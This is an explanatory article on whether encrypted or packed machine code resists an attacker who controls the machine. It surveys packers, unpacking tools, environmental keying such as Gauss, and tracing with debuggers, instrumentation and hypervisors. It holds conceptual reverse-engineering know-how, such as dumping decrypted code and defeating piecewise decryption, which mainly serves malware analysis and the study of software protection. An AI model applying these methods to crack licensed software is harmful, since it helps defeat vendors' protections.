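# Does encrypting machine code protect software from an attacker who owns the machine?

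## Machine code, encryption and the attacker who owns the machine

Software protection means shipping programs that customers can use but cannot easily read, copy or change. A program may contain an algorithm that a competitor would like to have, a check that the customer has paid, or a cryptographic key that unlocks a film, and many vendors encrypt or scramble their programs to protect these. Vendors face the same problem with an AI model that runs on a user's phone, where the valuable part is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In each case the customer's device has to run something that the vendor wants to hide from the customer. An old argument holds that hiding it cannot work against a determined attacker. Assessing that argument requires some knowledge of what a computer does when it runs a program, what encryption guarantees, and who the attacker is.

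### From a file to a running program

Programmers mostly write in languages people can read. A compiler translates what they write into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes directly, such as adding two numbers, copying a value from memory, or jumping to another instruction if the last result was zero. The machine code is stored in a file on disk, together with data such as the text the program will show on screen.

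The file follows a standard layout. Linux mostly uses a format called ELF, macOS uses Mach-O and Windows uses Portable Executable. The three formats serve much the same purpose but differ in detail. The online guide *Putting the “You” in CPU* explains the Linux format in its chapter *Becoming an Elf-Lord*. A header at the start of the file records the type of processor the code needs and the entry point, which is the memory address of the first instruction to run. A table lists the blocks of the file to load into memory and the permissions for each, which determine whether the program may read it, write to it or execute it as code. The machine code normally has its own section, marked as executable.

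When a user opens the program, the operating system reads this table and copies the blocks into memory, a step called loading. *The Abstraction*, a textbook chapter (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), explains that early systems loaded the whole program before starting it, while modern ones load pieces as the program needs them. The operating system also sets aside working memory and loads any shared libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that many programs use. Finally, it puts the address of the starting instruction into the program counter, a small store inside the processor that holds the address of the next instruction. The program is then running and is called a process.

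The processor then repeats one cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it (works out which operation the number stands for), executes it and moves to the next. *Introduction to Operating Systems* (2020), from the same textbook, gives the rate as millions or even billions of instructions a second. It also notes that the instructions themselves are in memory, so every fetch is a read from memory, and much of the later argument depends on this.

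Encrypted machine code has to be decrypted before the processor can run it. Otherwise, the processor would decode the encrypted bytes as whatever instructions they happened to match, and the program would almost certainly crash within moments. A packer, for instance, is a tool that adds a small routine to the program, which restores the original instructions in memory at run time.

Roundy and Miller (2013) note in *Binary-Code Obfuscations in Prevalent Packer Tools* that an analyst can collect an unprotected program's machine code from the executable section of its file, or from memory at any time during execution, because the code does not change while the program runs.

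### What encryption guarantees

Encryption uses a cipher (the method) and a key to turn readable data into ciphertext. With a sound modern cipher, nobody who lacks the key can feasibly recover the data, even if they know the cipher and have all the ciphertext. In *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, Doctorow (2004) recounts that senders once had to hide the messenger, the method and the message, but now need to hide only the key.

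Encryption gives strong protection, but only against people who don't have the key. When a shopper sends a credit-card number to an online store over an encrypted connection, eavesdroppers can't read it. But as Doctorow's *DRM talk for HP research* (2005) points out, the encryption doesn't restrict what the store does with the number afterwards.

Protection also depends on when the data is encrypted. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, describes data as *in transit* while it crosses a network, *at rest* while it is in storage, and *in use* while a computer processes it. Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop that was switched off, and an encrypted connection protects a download. Neither protects data in use. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Confidential computing* warns that unauthorised people may still read or modify data that is in clear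 text during processing. The consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) describes encryption in transit and at rest as common practice and protection in use as "the new frontier".

A commercial program passes through all three states. The vendor can encrypt the download and the installed file with ordinary tools, but protecting the program becomes difficult when the customer runs it.

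### The man at the end

Cryptography usually protects a trustworthy sender and receiver from an outsider on the channel between them. Software protection, however, has "no trusted end-points", according to a slide in Schrittwieser's *Protecting Software Against Man-At-The-End Attacks*.

Doctorow uses the example of the DVD. A studio sells a customer an encrypted disc and a player that can decrypt it. The customer will only buy the disc if it plays, so the studio has to supply the ciphertext, the cipher and the key to the person it regards as the attacker. Doctorow was campaigning against digital rights management (DRM, technical limits on what buyers may do with media) for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and this version of his argument is slightly too simple. The key is inside the player, and a customer can own the player without having read the key. Most of the dispute is about how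 hard it is for the owner to extract the key.

Academic researchers describe the same situation in more neutral terms. Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues (2011), in *Software Protection*, call it the "man-at-the-end" (MATE) scenario, in contrast to the man in the middle, who taps a connection. The man at the end operates the device and has physical access to it and full control of its software. Some recent work, including Canavese, Regano and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic selection of protections to mitigate risks against software applications*, expands MATE as "Machine-At-The-End".

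*Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 571 papers, lists debuggers, emulators, disassemblers and custom operating systems among the tools of an attacker with full control of the machine. These tools expose the program's internal state as it runs. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) adds that attackers do this work in their own labs, which removes most of what defenders rely on elsewhere in computer security. The attacker can pause the program, repeat a run with one thing changed, and fail many times without an administrator noticing. The program can't count on the operating system for help, because the attacker controls that too. The attacker can also take measurements from the hardware itself. Schneier (2006), in a post filed under *Entries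 Tagged "DRM"*, describes attacks that recover secrets from a device's timing, power use or radiation.

In *Engineering Code Obfuscation* (2016), Collberg recommends that defenders assume the attacker completely understands the protection system, including its source code. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a cipher should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Most customers are not attackers of this kind, so the assumption is best read as a design standard. Those who are have varied motives. Collberg mentions householders who alter a smart electricity meter to avoid paying, and users of a photo-sharing app who defeat its automatic deletion. With malware, the roles are reversed. Malware writers protect their code in similar ways, and the attacker with full control of the machine is a security analyst trying to find out what the code does.

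### What the attacker wants

Attackers have four common aims, and a protection against one may be useless against another.

- **Reading an algorithm.** A competitor wants to know how the program does something. This usually takes the most work, since the attacker has to understand a substantial piece of code.
- **Extracting a secret.** The target is often a cryptographic key, which may be only a few dozen bytes long. The attacker needs to find where the program uses it and can ignore nearly everything else.
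- **Removing a check.** The attacker has to locate one decision, such as whether a licence is valid, and change its outcome.
- **Copying the program.** This can require no understanding at all. If an encrypted program carries everything it needs to decrypt itself, a byte-for-byte copy will run just as well as the original.

Canavese and colleagues work through an example that involves several of these aims. An app generates one-time passwords for services such as online banking, and asks for a PIN before it produces one. The app's owner marked 22 parts of the code as needing protection. The function that checks the PIN needs *integrity*, because altering it to accept any PIN would help an attacker a lot, while just reading it would not. The function that derives the key to the stored secrets needs *confidentiality*, because an attacker who reads the key can get the secrets.

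They identify two ways an attacker can change the PIN check. The attacker can find the function in the program file and edit it there, or pause the running program in a debugger when it asks for the PIN and edit the function in memory. Encrypting the file hinders the first method but not the second, because the code has already been decrypted by then.

Falcarin and colleagues pair each kind of attack with its own defence. Obfuscation makes code harder to understand, and tamper-proofing detects changes and responds, for example by preventing the program from running. Their defence against copying is watermarking, which hides an identifier in each customer's copy. A watermark leaves the copy fully usable and only helps the vendor trace who leaked it.

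### Obfuscation and legal protection

Encrypted and obfuscated programs work differently, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Encrypted code cannot run until something decrypts it, and the key restores the original exactly. Obfuscated code runs as it is, without a key, and usually no step restores the original.

*Breaking Abstractions and Unstructuring Data Structures* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1998) defines an obfuscating transformation as one that turns a program P into a more obscure program P′ with the same observable behaviour. "Observable" means what the user experiences, so P′ may be slower or take more memory. One of the paper's examples inserts a test that runs the next statement only if 7y² − 1 ≠ x². The test always succeeds for whole numbers, because any square leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 on division by 7, whereas 7y² − 1 leaves 6. The program therefore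 behaves as before, but an analyst or automatic tool that misses the number theory has to allow for the case where the test fails.

Obfuscation gives a weaker kind of security than a cipher. Breaking a good cipher without the key is infeasible under well-studied mathematical assumptions, while the obscurity in the 1998 definition has no exact measure. Collberg and colleagues say that obfuscation can never completely protect a program, and present it as a cheap way to make reverse engineering uneconomic.

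Legal protection penalises certain uses of a program without changing the program itself. Copyright forbids unauthorised copies but does not cover programming techniques, so a reverse engineer who has learned how a program works could write a new one from scratch without infringing. The patent *Obfuscation techniques for enhancing software security* makes this point in arguing for technical protection alongside the law. Patents cover more than copyright, but enforcing them is slow and expensive, especially for small developers facing large competitors. Anticircumvention laws penalise breaking the technical lock itself. Doctorow, a critic of these laws, describes them as also banning tools for breaking the lock and instructions for making those tools. Legal protection can deter a company with assets and a reputation, but it does much less to deter an anonymous attacker abroad.

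### The argument in four premises

Collberg and Nagra's textbook *Surreptitious Software* (2009; first chapter online as InformIT's *What Is Surreptitious Software?*) argues that a developer, Doris, cannot protect a secret in her program by encrypting the program before she sells it to Axel. Axel has to be able to execute the program, so at some point it and the secret must exist in clear text.

That is persuasive, but it leaves several steps unstated. In full, the argument runs:

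1. To run, code must appear unencrypted on the user's machine.
2. The machine's owner can observe everything it does.
3. What the owner observes suffices to read, copy or alter the program.
4. The attacker can afford the work.

Therefore, encrypting machine code does not protect it from a determined attacker who owns the machine.

If any of the four premises is false for a particular program and attacker, the argument fails in that case. Each of the main families of protection can be understood as an attempt to make one of the premises false.

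Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, is a possible counterexample to the claim that code must appear unencrypted. A vendor can also avoid exposing the code by keeping it on its own server and sending customers only results. Collberg, Thomborson and Low listed this option in 1998, with the drawback that the program performs much worse than it would locally. Packers still expose the unencrypted code on the attacker's machine, but they are designed to hide when this happens.

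Trusted execution environments are designed to stop the owner from observing everything. They are parts of a processor that keep code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The 1998 paper also anticipated this idea, stating that encryption protects a program only if decryption and execution both take place entirely in hardware. How well such hardware works is an empirical question. Collberg notes that attackers have broken tamper-resistant devices before, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) cautions that the technology is not a "singular, monolithic security control" and that its benefits depend on how deeply a system integrates it.

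Obfuscation lets the attacker see everything but tries to make what they see useless, so it conflicts with premise 3. So do custom interpreters, which run code written in a private instruction set, and white-box ciphers, which try to hide a key inside running code. Whether these methods protect the software depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Seeing everything is very often enough for someone who only wants a working copy, but it may be just the start of the work for someone who wants to understand an algorithm.

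Most commercial protection, though, aims to make attacks too expensive. De Sutter and colleagues accept that attackers with enough time and resources always defeat the practical protections now available, and they say the defender's goal is to make the attacker's return on investment negative. Their survey leaves out cryptographic forms of obfuscation, which they judge unready for practical use. Basile and colleagues give the main reason, which is that techniques with strong guarantees slow programs down by orders of magnitude. Protection that only delays attackers can still be worthwhile. A computer game earns most of its revenue shortly after release, and the InformIT chapter notes that its developer may be happy with a few extra weeks before pirated copies appear.

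## Packed programs that decrypt themselves in memory

Packers are a good test of the first premise, that code must appear unencrypted on the user's machine to run. A packed file contains everything needed to restore the original program. Most of the evidence comes from malware research. Roundy and Miller cite figures showing that at least 75% of malware is packed, so antivirus researchers have worked hard to recover the original code automatically. Their findings apply fairly well to commercial software, because vendors and malware writers often use the same packers.

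### From encrypted file to running code

The free packer UPX is a useful model, since Roundy and Miller describe most other packers as elaborations of its basic scheme. UPX only compresses programs, but a packer that encrypts them works in the same order:

1. The operating system loads the packed file. The original code is now in memory, but only as encrypted data. The file's header gives the restoring routine as the entry point, so the processor starts there.
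2. The restoring routine decrypts the data, using a key that the file contains or that the routine can compute. It writes the result to the addresses that the code had in the original program, because many instructions refer to fixed addresses and might fail anywhere else.
3. The routine rebuilds the import address table, which lists where in memory the program can find operating-system functions, such as the one for opening a file. Packers usually remove the original table because it gives away a lot about what a program does.
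4. The routine jumps to the original entry point, the instruction at which the program started before packing. From then on the program runs as usual.

Six bytes are enough to show the decryption. On the x86 processors found in most PCs, the bytes B8 2A 00 00 00 C3 (in hexadecimal) form a complete function that returns the number 42. A toy packer can encrypt them with XOR, an operation that compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR twice with the same key restores the original byte, so the same operation encrypts and decrypts. With the key 5A, memory looks like this:

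| Address | Before the routine runs | After the routine runs | Meaning after decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | E2 | B8 | Put the next four bytes in a register |
| 2001 | 70 | 2A | 42, the lowest byte of the number |
| 2002 | 5A | 00 | Rest of the number |
| 2003 | 5A | 00 | Rest of the number |
| 2004 | 5A | 00 | Rest of the number |
| 2005 | 99 | C3 | Return to the caller |

If the processor started at address 2000 before the bytes there were restored, it would read E2 70 as an instruction to count down and perhaps jump 112 bytes ahead, which has nothing to do with the function. The restoring routine therefore runs first. It applies XOR with 5A to each of the six bytes and writes the result back in place. After the sixth byte, it jumps to 2000.

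XOR with a single byte is a very weak cipher, and here the three zeros in the original became copies of the key. A real packer could use AES, the standard modern cipher, and nobody could then guess the key from the ciphertext. But memory would look the same after decryption, and the routine would still need to obtain the AES key.

If the key is in the file, an analyst can recover the code without running the program. One way is to copy the unpacking routine out of the file and turn it into a separate tool. *Automatic Static Unpacking of Malware Binaries*, by Coogan, Debray and colleagues, tries to automate this, because packed malware may resist monitoring or wait for a certain time or event before it unpacks. *Reverse Engineering Self-Modifying Code*, by Debray and Patel, also tries to isolate the unpacking routine. Roundy and Miller considered this approach promising but noted that nobody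 had yet shown it working on a broad sample of real malware. Most unpacking tools instead run the program and let it decrypt itself.

### The write-then-execute rule

A packed program has to write bytes into memory and then run them as instructions. Ordinary programs rarely do this, apart from systems such as Java that generate machine code as they run. The slides for *PinDemonium*, a 2016 Black Hat talk about one unpacking tool, present this as the common behaviour that makes a generic unpacker possible, one that works without recognising the particular packer.

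The tool runs the program under observation, for example in an emulator, which is software that imitates a processor. It keeps a set W of every address the program has written to. Before each instruction executes, the tool checks whether its address is in W. In the toy example, the routine's own instructions came from the file, so their addresses are not in W. Once the loop has finished, W contains the addresses 2000 to 2005. When the program jumps to 2000, the tool finds that address in W and saves a copy of that memory, which now holds the decrypted function. It also records 2000 as the likely original entry point. The tool doesn't need to find the key or identify the cipher the packer used.

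Several tools from the 2000s rely on this idea but detect the new code differently. Renovo marks every byte the program writes as "dirty". When the program executes a dirty byte, Renovo saves the memory, marks everything as clean and carries on, in case the new code unpacks another layer. *Pandora's Bochs* (Böhne, 2008) describes a similar tool that marks only the memory around the jump into dirty code as clean. Some packers jump briefly into newly written memory before they reach the real entry point, and marking everything as clean at that moment made the tool miss it.

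In *PolyUnpack*, Royal, Halpin and colleagues (2006) introduced a tool of the same name that looks for new code without tracking writes. It first lists the instruction sequences it can find in the file. Then it runs the program one instruction at a time and compares each sequence with the list. A sequence that is not on the list must have appeared during the run. Comparing every step is slow, and Böhne gives an average of about 17 minutes for one packed program.

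All these tools have trouble deciding when to stop. A program could run a long calculation and unpack more code only if the calculation ends, so a tool that could always predict whether more code will appear could also predict whether any calculation will end. That is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Böhne notes that detecting further unpacking is therefore undecidable, so his tool stops when no new code has appeared for a while or when a time limit runs out. The theoretical result doesn't help a software vendor much, because customers expect a program to start within seconds and the restoring routine can't postpone its work for long.

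### How well the tools work

Renovo's developers packed one program with 14 packers, using one of them in two configurations. According to Böhne, Renovo unpacked 12 of the 15 resulting samples and recovered parts of the original program from another. It extracted some hidden layers from the other two but could not restore the original code.

Böhne tested his own tool on the download program Wget, packed with 30 different packers, and compared the results byte by byte with the original. For 28 of the 30 packers, more than 99% of the bytes in the recovered code section matched. For the other two, ANDpakk2 and Armadillo, the tool had not finished unpacking after an hour.

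He also tried to turn the recovered memory back into a working program file, but this worked without problems for only 18 of the 30. Some packers had altered the program as well as encrypting it. PESpin, for instance, moved the program's first instructions into its own code and scattered jumps between them. Others routed calls to operating-system functions through scrambled intermediate code. The saved memory may be enough for an attacker who wants to read an algorithm, but distributing an altered version that runs without the packer requires more repairs.

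The evidence on real malware is less exact, because researchers seldom have the original program to compare with. Böhne ran his tool on 409 samples from a honeynet, a network of decoy computers, at RWTH Aachen University. Of these, 361 started, 343 executed memory they had written, and the tool produced an unpacked image for 332. As a rough check, he searched the files for the names of Windows registry keys, which hold settings that malware often changes. Two of the packed samples contained such names, compared with 250 of the unpacked ones. The tool had therefore exposed hidden text in most cases, but this doesn't show that it had recovered each program in full.

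A decade later, Cheng, Ming and colleagues described BinUnpack in *Towards Paving the Way for Large-Scale Windows Malware Analysis*. Instead of the write-then-execute rule, the tool uses the import address table that the restoring routine rebuilds for the original program. A packed file starts with only a small table, which that routine uses to call the operating system. In one example, the original program imported 575 functions, and some packed versions imported only two. When the program makes a call through a table that did not exist at the start, the original code has almost certainly begun to run. BinUnpack saves the memory at that point and can ignore all the earlier layers.

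Cheng and colleagues packed one piece of malware in 38 ways, using 28 single packers, eight combinations of two packers, and two configurations of Themida, a commercial protector. BinUnpack recovered the code in every case, in 0.2 seconds on average. They compared it with three tools that follow the write-then-execute rule. The best of these finished on 29 of the 38 versions, though on the one packed with ACProtect it ran for 256 seconds and returned the wrong layer. BinUnpack also recovered the code from all 22 packed versions of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome in the study, which are closer to what a commercial vendor would ship.

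Their largest test covered 238,835 packed malware samples, with a reported success rate of 97.3%. For most samples they had no original to compare against, so they used indirect measures such as entropy, which rates how random the bytes look. Encrypted data looks almost perfectly random and machine code does not, so a fall in entropy suggests that the program was decrypted, but not that all of it was recovered. The failures included files that would not run and packers that quit early, in some cases because they detected no mouse movement.

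### Layers and partial decryption

Packer developers have responded by making the decrypted code harder to find. The simplest way is to add layers, so that one restoring routine decrypts another, which decrypts a third, and so on. The original code does not have to be in the last layer. A sample packed with ACProtect had 216 layers, with the original code in the second and the packer's own routines in the rest.

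*SoK* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2015) classifies packers by how hard it is to retrieve the original code. It applies this classification to 685 samples made with off-the-shelf packers and to 6,088 malware samples with custom packing, collected between 2007 and 2014.

| Type | How the original code appears in memory | Off-the-shelf | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One routine restores all of it, then the program starts | 25.3% | 7.3% |
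| II | Several layers run in sequence, then the program starts | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| III | Several layers run with jumps back and forth, then the program starts | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| IV | All of it is present at some moment, but packer code keeps running alongside the program | 12.6% | 13.8% |
| V | The packer restores it piece by piece and leaves each piece in place | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| VI | The packer restores it piece by piece and hides each piece again after use | 1.8% | 0.2% |

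In Types I to IV, the whole original program is unencrypted in memory at some point. These types make up 97% of the off-the-shelf samples and 99% of the custom ones, so for nearly all the packed programs in the study, a single well-timed copy of memory would have captured the whole original.

These figures describe what malware writers chose, and software vendors' choices may differ. They also leave out protectors that translate the original machine code into a private instruction set and never restore it. The boundaries between some types depended on rules of thumb for telling packer code from program code. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found no trend towards the more complex types over the years. They suggest that Type III may already be complex enough to get past automated scanners, while piecewise decryption takes more work to build and slows the program down.

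Armadillo, a product sold for protecting legitimate software, has a setting that decrypts a program piece by piece. The program runs in a child process, with its memory pages (blocks of 4,096 bytes) marked as not executable. When the child reaches one of these pages, the processor raises an exception, and the parent process writes the decrypted page into the child's memory. The child then continues until it reaches another protected page. Only one piece of the program is readable at a time, so a single copy of memory captures very little of it.

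Other packers decrypt smaller pieces at a time. Themida lets developers mark regions of their source code, such as individual functions. It decrypts each marked region just before that region runs and encrypts it again afterwards. The smaller the pieces, the more often the packer has to decrypt and re-encrypt code, and the slower the program becomes. At the extreme, a design in issue 63 of the hacker magazine *Phrack* keeps at most 24 bytes of the protected code in plaintext at any moment.

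### Collecting the pieces

Even a 24-byte limit doesn't stop an observer who watches for the whole run. Suppose the toy packer decrypted one instruction at a time and re-encrypted it after use. The function has two instructions, one of five bytes and one of a single byte. Memory would pass through these states:

| Moment | Bytes at addresses 2000 to 2005 |
|---|---|
| Before the first instruction | E2 70 5A 5A 5A 99 |
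| During the first instruction | B8 2A 00 00 00 99 |
| During the second instruction | E2 70 5A 5A 5A C3 |
| Afterwards | E2 70 5A 5A 5A 99 |

The complete function is never in memory at once, but an observer who saves the first five bytes from the second state and the last byte from the third has all six.

The same reasoning applies to a program of any size. Let P(t) be the bytes in plaintext at time t. However small the packer keeps P(t), each instruction must be in P(t) when it runs, so the union of all the P(t) over a run contains every instruction that ran. If a run uses 100,000 bytes of code and the packer reveals at most 24 at a time, the observer needs at least 4,167 copies of memory. Collecting them by hand would be tedious, but a program that records each instruction as it executes can easily capture the same code.

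The observer has to keep track of the order in which the copies were made. MoleBox, for example, repeatedly decrypts sensitive code into one buffer, so the same address holds different instructions at different times. Roundy and Miller note that tools which only track whole memory pages can't capture code that the program has since overwritten. Tools that track individual instructions capture this code, but they slow the program by orders of magnitude.

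Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of reassembly on a malware sample whose major functions they had protected with Themida, which meant they could recover only one function at a time. BinUnpack made a series of memory copies and joined them, taking 0.85 seconds in total. Of the antivirus products they consulted, 36 recognised the malware without any packer, six recognised the packed form, and 30 recognised the reassembled code.

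### Code that does not run

A program that decrypts all its code at the start puts even its unused functions in memory, where an observer can read them. If the program instead decrypts its code piece by piece, any function that it doesn't call during the observed run stays encrypted. This might be a feature that the observer didn't try, or an error handler for a fault that never occurred. Some malware in the study by Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues decrypts one function at a time according to commands from its operator's server, so an observer learns little from a sample that receives no commands.

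In most cases this only delays the attacker, who can run the program again with different inputs, a different date or a changed branch. Cheng and colleagues mention research that explores several paths through packed code automatically. The attacker can also apply the restoring routine directly to each encrypted piece, regardless of what the program would normally do. These methods work because the key for every piece is available on the machine, even if the program doesn't use it.

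### When the machine does not have the key

A packed program doesn't have to contain its key. James Riordan and Bruce Schneier's *Environmental Key Generation Towards Clueless Agents* (1998) describes how a program can compute the key from something in its surroundings, such as the contents of a particular file or web page. Until the program finds the right surroundings, neither it nor anyone studying it has the key.

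The method uses a hash function H, which turns any input into a short, fixed-length value and is infeasible to reverse. Let N be the secret feature of the surroundings. The developer encrypts the code with the key K = H(N) and stores only the ciphertext and the check value M = H(H(N)) in the program. When the program runs, it collects candidates for N and hashes each one twice. If the result equals M, the candidate is right, and hashing it once gives the key. An analyst can read the whole procedure, including M, but can't reverse the hash to get H(N) or N from M.

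An ordinary conditional check offers much less protection than a key derived from the environment. Suppose a program decrypts itself with key 5A if the computer's name is ALPHA. An analyst can read the name and the key, or just skip the check. If the program derives its key from the environment instead, skipping the check makes it decrypt with the wrong key and produce garbage.

The analyst can still guess N, so the strength of the method depends on how many values are plausible. If N is a date in this century, there are fewer than 37,000 candidates, and a laptop can try them almost instantly. A computer name or folder name is harder to guess but may appear in a list of common names. If N is a random 128-bit number, an average search would take about five billion billion years at a trillion guesses a second.

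The best-known real case is Gauss, a piece of spyware that the security company Kaspersky Lab described in August 2012 and had found mostly on computers in Lebanon. One of its modules carried an encrypted payload. To find the key, Gauss combined entries from the computer's program search path with the names of folders in its Program Files directory, added a fixed value, and hashed the result 10,000 times with MD5. If the final hash matched a stored value, Gauss derived the key from the same names. The repeated hashing meant that each guess took about 10,000 times as much computation. Kaspersky's researchers could follow every step, but they tried millions of combinations of known names without success, then published the encrypted data and asked cryptographers for help. Ten years later, no decryption was publicly known.

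Gauss used two outdated algorithms, the MD5 hash and, for its payload, the RC4 cipher. MD5 already had serious known weaknesses, but they concern finding two inputs with the same hash, which doesn't help anyone work out an unknown input from its hash. The payload still stayed secret from people who had complete copies of the program and full control of their machines, because none of those machines had the right combination of names. A packed program that uses AES but stores the key in its own file is much easier to decrypt.

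This is a narrow exception to the argument that encryption must fail. On the intended target, the key is available and the payload decrypts itself, so anyone monitoring that computer could record the decrypted code. A commercial vendor wants its program to run for every paying customer, so each customer's computer must contain the information needed to derive the key. The vendor could derive the key from serial numbers in the customer's hardware, which would stop an unmodified copy of the file from working on another computer. But the customer could still run the program on the licensed computer and save the decrypted code from memory.

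### Keeping code on a server

Vendors can also keep the key on their own server and send it over the internet only after the program proves that the customer has a valid licence. They can then refuse people who haven't paid, or stop issuing keys for a version that attackers have broken. This protects the code until the key arrives. After that, one paying customer with an unpacking tool can save the decrypted code and share it, as with any other packed program. Sending keys for one function at a time delays this but does not prevent it, since the customer can save each function as it is decrypted.

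Keeping the function on the server and sending back only its results gives stronger protection. The function's machine code never reaches the customer in any form, so controlling their own machine gives the customer no access to it. The first premise still holds for any code that runs on the customer's machine.

The customer still sees the inputs and the answers, which can be enough to copy a simple function. If the input is a single byte, 256 queries produce a complete table of answers, and the customer no longer needs the server. Functions with many possible inputs are harder to copy this way, although an attacker may be able to guess the rule from a modest number of examples. The vendor can limit the number of queries, with some inconvenience to heavy users. It must also pay to keep the servers running for as long as customers rely on the program, and customers need a connection whenever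 they use the function. The delay alone would rule out using a server for something that runs thousands of times a second, such as part of a game's graphics.

The vendor has no such option if a packed program has to run on its own. The file must include the key or a way to get it, and the decrypted instructions must be in memory when the processor reaches them. A stronger cipher changes neither requirement. As with Doctorow's DVD player, the weak point is that the vendor has to supply the key.

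## Watching a program with debuggers, emulators and hypervisors

Unpacking tools work only if they can detect when a program writes to memory and then runs what it wrote. They rely on the second premise, that the machine's owner can observe everything the machine does. The owner of an ordinary PC can replace any software on it, including the operating system, so in principle the owner can observe every part of a run. In practice, observation may slow the program so much that the attacker never reaches the interesting part, or the program may detect that it is being observed and stop.

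An execution trace is a record of every instruction a program ran, in order. Gnaedig, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2010), in *Unconditional self-modifying code elimination with dynamic compiler optimizations*, give the trace of a small program that decrypts itself and then computes the factorial of 4 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). It has 42 steps:

| Steps | Address | What the processor did |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 401048 | Set a counter to 4 and found the encrypted bytes |
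| 3–26 | 40104E | Decrypted four bytes with XOR, four times over |
| 27 | 40105E | Called the decrypted code at 12FF64 |
| 28–29 | 12FF64 | Set a counter to 4 and the result to 1 |
| 30–41 | 12FF6E | Multiplied the result by the counter and reduced the counter by 1, four times over |
| 42 | 12FF73 | Returned |

The file contains the multiplication only in encrypted form, but the trace shows it in full. Gnaedig and colleagues worked backwards from the decrypted bytes to the instructions that had produced them, then deleted those instructions from the trace. The remaining instructions plainly compute a factorial. A trace leaves out any code that did not run.

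### Four kinds of observer

An attacker can collect all or part of a trace with four kinds of tool. In *Unveiling Dynamic Binary Instrumentation Techniques*, Llorente-Vazquez, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of each kind, using 16 benchmark runs of ten programs. The last column gives the overhead when the tool is in place but not yet monitoring anything.

| Observer (tool tested) | Where it sits | What it sees | Effect on speed |
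|---|---|---|---|
| Debugger (GDB) | In a separate process on the same operating system | One program's registers and memory, whenever the program stops | Almost none |
| Dynamic binary instrumentation (Pin) | In the program's own memory | Every instruction that one program runs | Up to 12 times slower |
| Whole-system emulator (Bochs) | Beneath the operating system, in place of the processor | Every instruction and memory access in the system | 20 to 120 times slower |
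| Hypervisor (Drakvuf) | Beneath the operating system, on the real processor | Chosen events anywhere in the system | Almost none |

A debugger stops a program at chosen points. To set a breakpoint, it usually replaces the first byte of an instruction with CC, a one-byte instruction that makes the processor interrupt the program and alert the debugger. Most PC processors also have registers for four breakpoint addresses, which let the debugger set breakpoints without changing the code. The debugger can also set the trap flag, a bit that makes the processor interrupt the program after every instruction.

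Each time a debugger interrupts a program, the operating system has to switch to the debugger and back. GDB's breakpoints added less overhead than Pin only up to about 100 stops per 100 million instructions. For recording every instruction, GDB was more than 100,000 times slower than Pin, so a trace that adds one second with Pin would add more than a day with GDB. Debuggers are therefore best for examining a few places closely.

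The emulator Bochs fetches each instruction, decodes it and applies its effect to simulated registers and memory. The observer can add a check at any of these steps. The whole operating system runs inside the emulator. Some emulators run faster by translating instructions in blocks. One of these, PANDA, can also record a run and replay it exactly, so an analyst can leave slow analysis until after the program has finished.

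### Running a rewritten copy

Dynamic binary instrumentation adds observation code to a program as it runs. Pin and similar tools do this by never running the original instructions at all:

1. The tool reads instructions from the program until it reaches one that can send the processor elsewhere, such as a jump, call or return. These instructions form a block.
2. It copies the block into a separate area of memory, the code cache. It inserts the observation code and changes the last instruction so that control returns to the tool.
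3. The processor runs the copy directly.
4. The tool works out where the original program would have gone next, then prepares that block or reuses a copy it already has.

Pin needs to translate a loop only once, even if the loop runs a million times. Llorente-Vazquez and colleagues found particularly large overhead on a compiler benchmark that had a lot of code and a short run, which gave Pin little chance to reuse its translations.

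Self-decrypting programs complicate this method because they may change the original code after the tool has copied it. *Generic Unpacking of Self-modifying, Aggressive, Packed Binary Programs* (Bania, 2009) describes MmmBop, a tool Bania wrote after Pin failed on packers such as tElock and PESpin. MmmBop keeps only one block in its cache. When the program writes to memory, MmmBop checks whether the write changed the original of that block and, if so, replaces the copy.

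The copy also runs at a different address from the original, and some packers depend on that original address. PESpin's restoring routine makes a call, which stores the address of the following instruction so that the program can return there. The routine reads this address, adds 18 and modifies the bytes at the resulting address. If the stored address pointed into the code cache, the routine would modify the wrong bytes and fail. MmmBop therefore stores the address that the original code would have stored. It makes a similar correction when a program causes an error on purpose and then inspects the address where the error occurred.

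Bania tested MmmBop on the Windows game FreeCell, packed with each of nine packers. It found the original entry point in under half a second for UPX and about 18 seconds for PESpin, whose restoring routine moved between blocks 9.2 million times. The tool handled only single-threaded restoring routines. Against a packer that uses a custom interpreter, it could record a trace but not recover the original code.

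### Watching from beneath the operating system

Modern PC processors have a mode with more privilege than the operating system. A hypervisor runs in this mode, while the guest system runs on the real processor at close to full speed. Certain events cause an exit, in which the processor pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor can choose many of these events.

Memory permissions are one way to choose them. The hypervisor controls an extra set of tables that govern the guest's access to physical memory, with separate permissions to read, write and execute each page. In the earlier example of a toy packer that decrypts six bytes at address 2000, a hypervisor could catch the decrypted function like this:

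1. It removes permission to write to the page that contains address 2000.
2. The restoring routine tries to write the first decrypted byte, which causes an exit. The hypervisor notes the page, allows writing and removes permission to execute.
3. The routine writes all six bytes at full speed.
4. The program jumps to 2000, which causes another exit. The hypervisor saves the page with the decrypted function in it.

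The operating system's own page tables stay the same throughout, so the program would find nothing unusual there.

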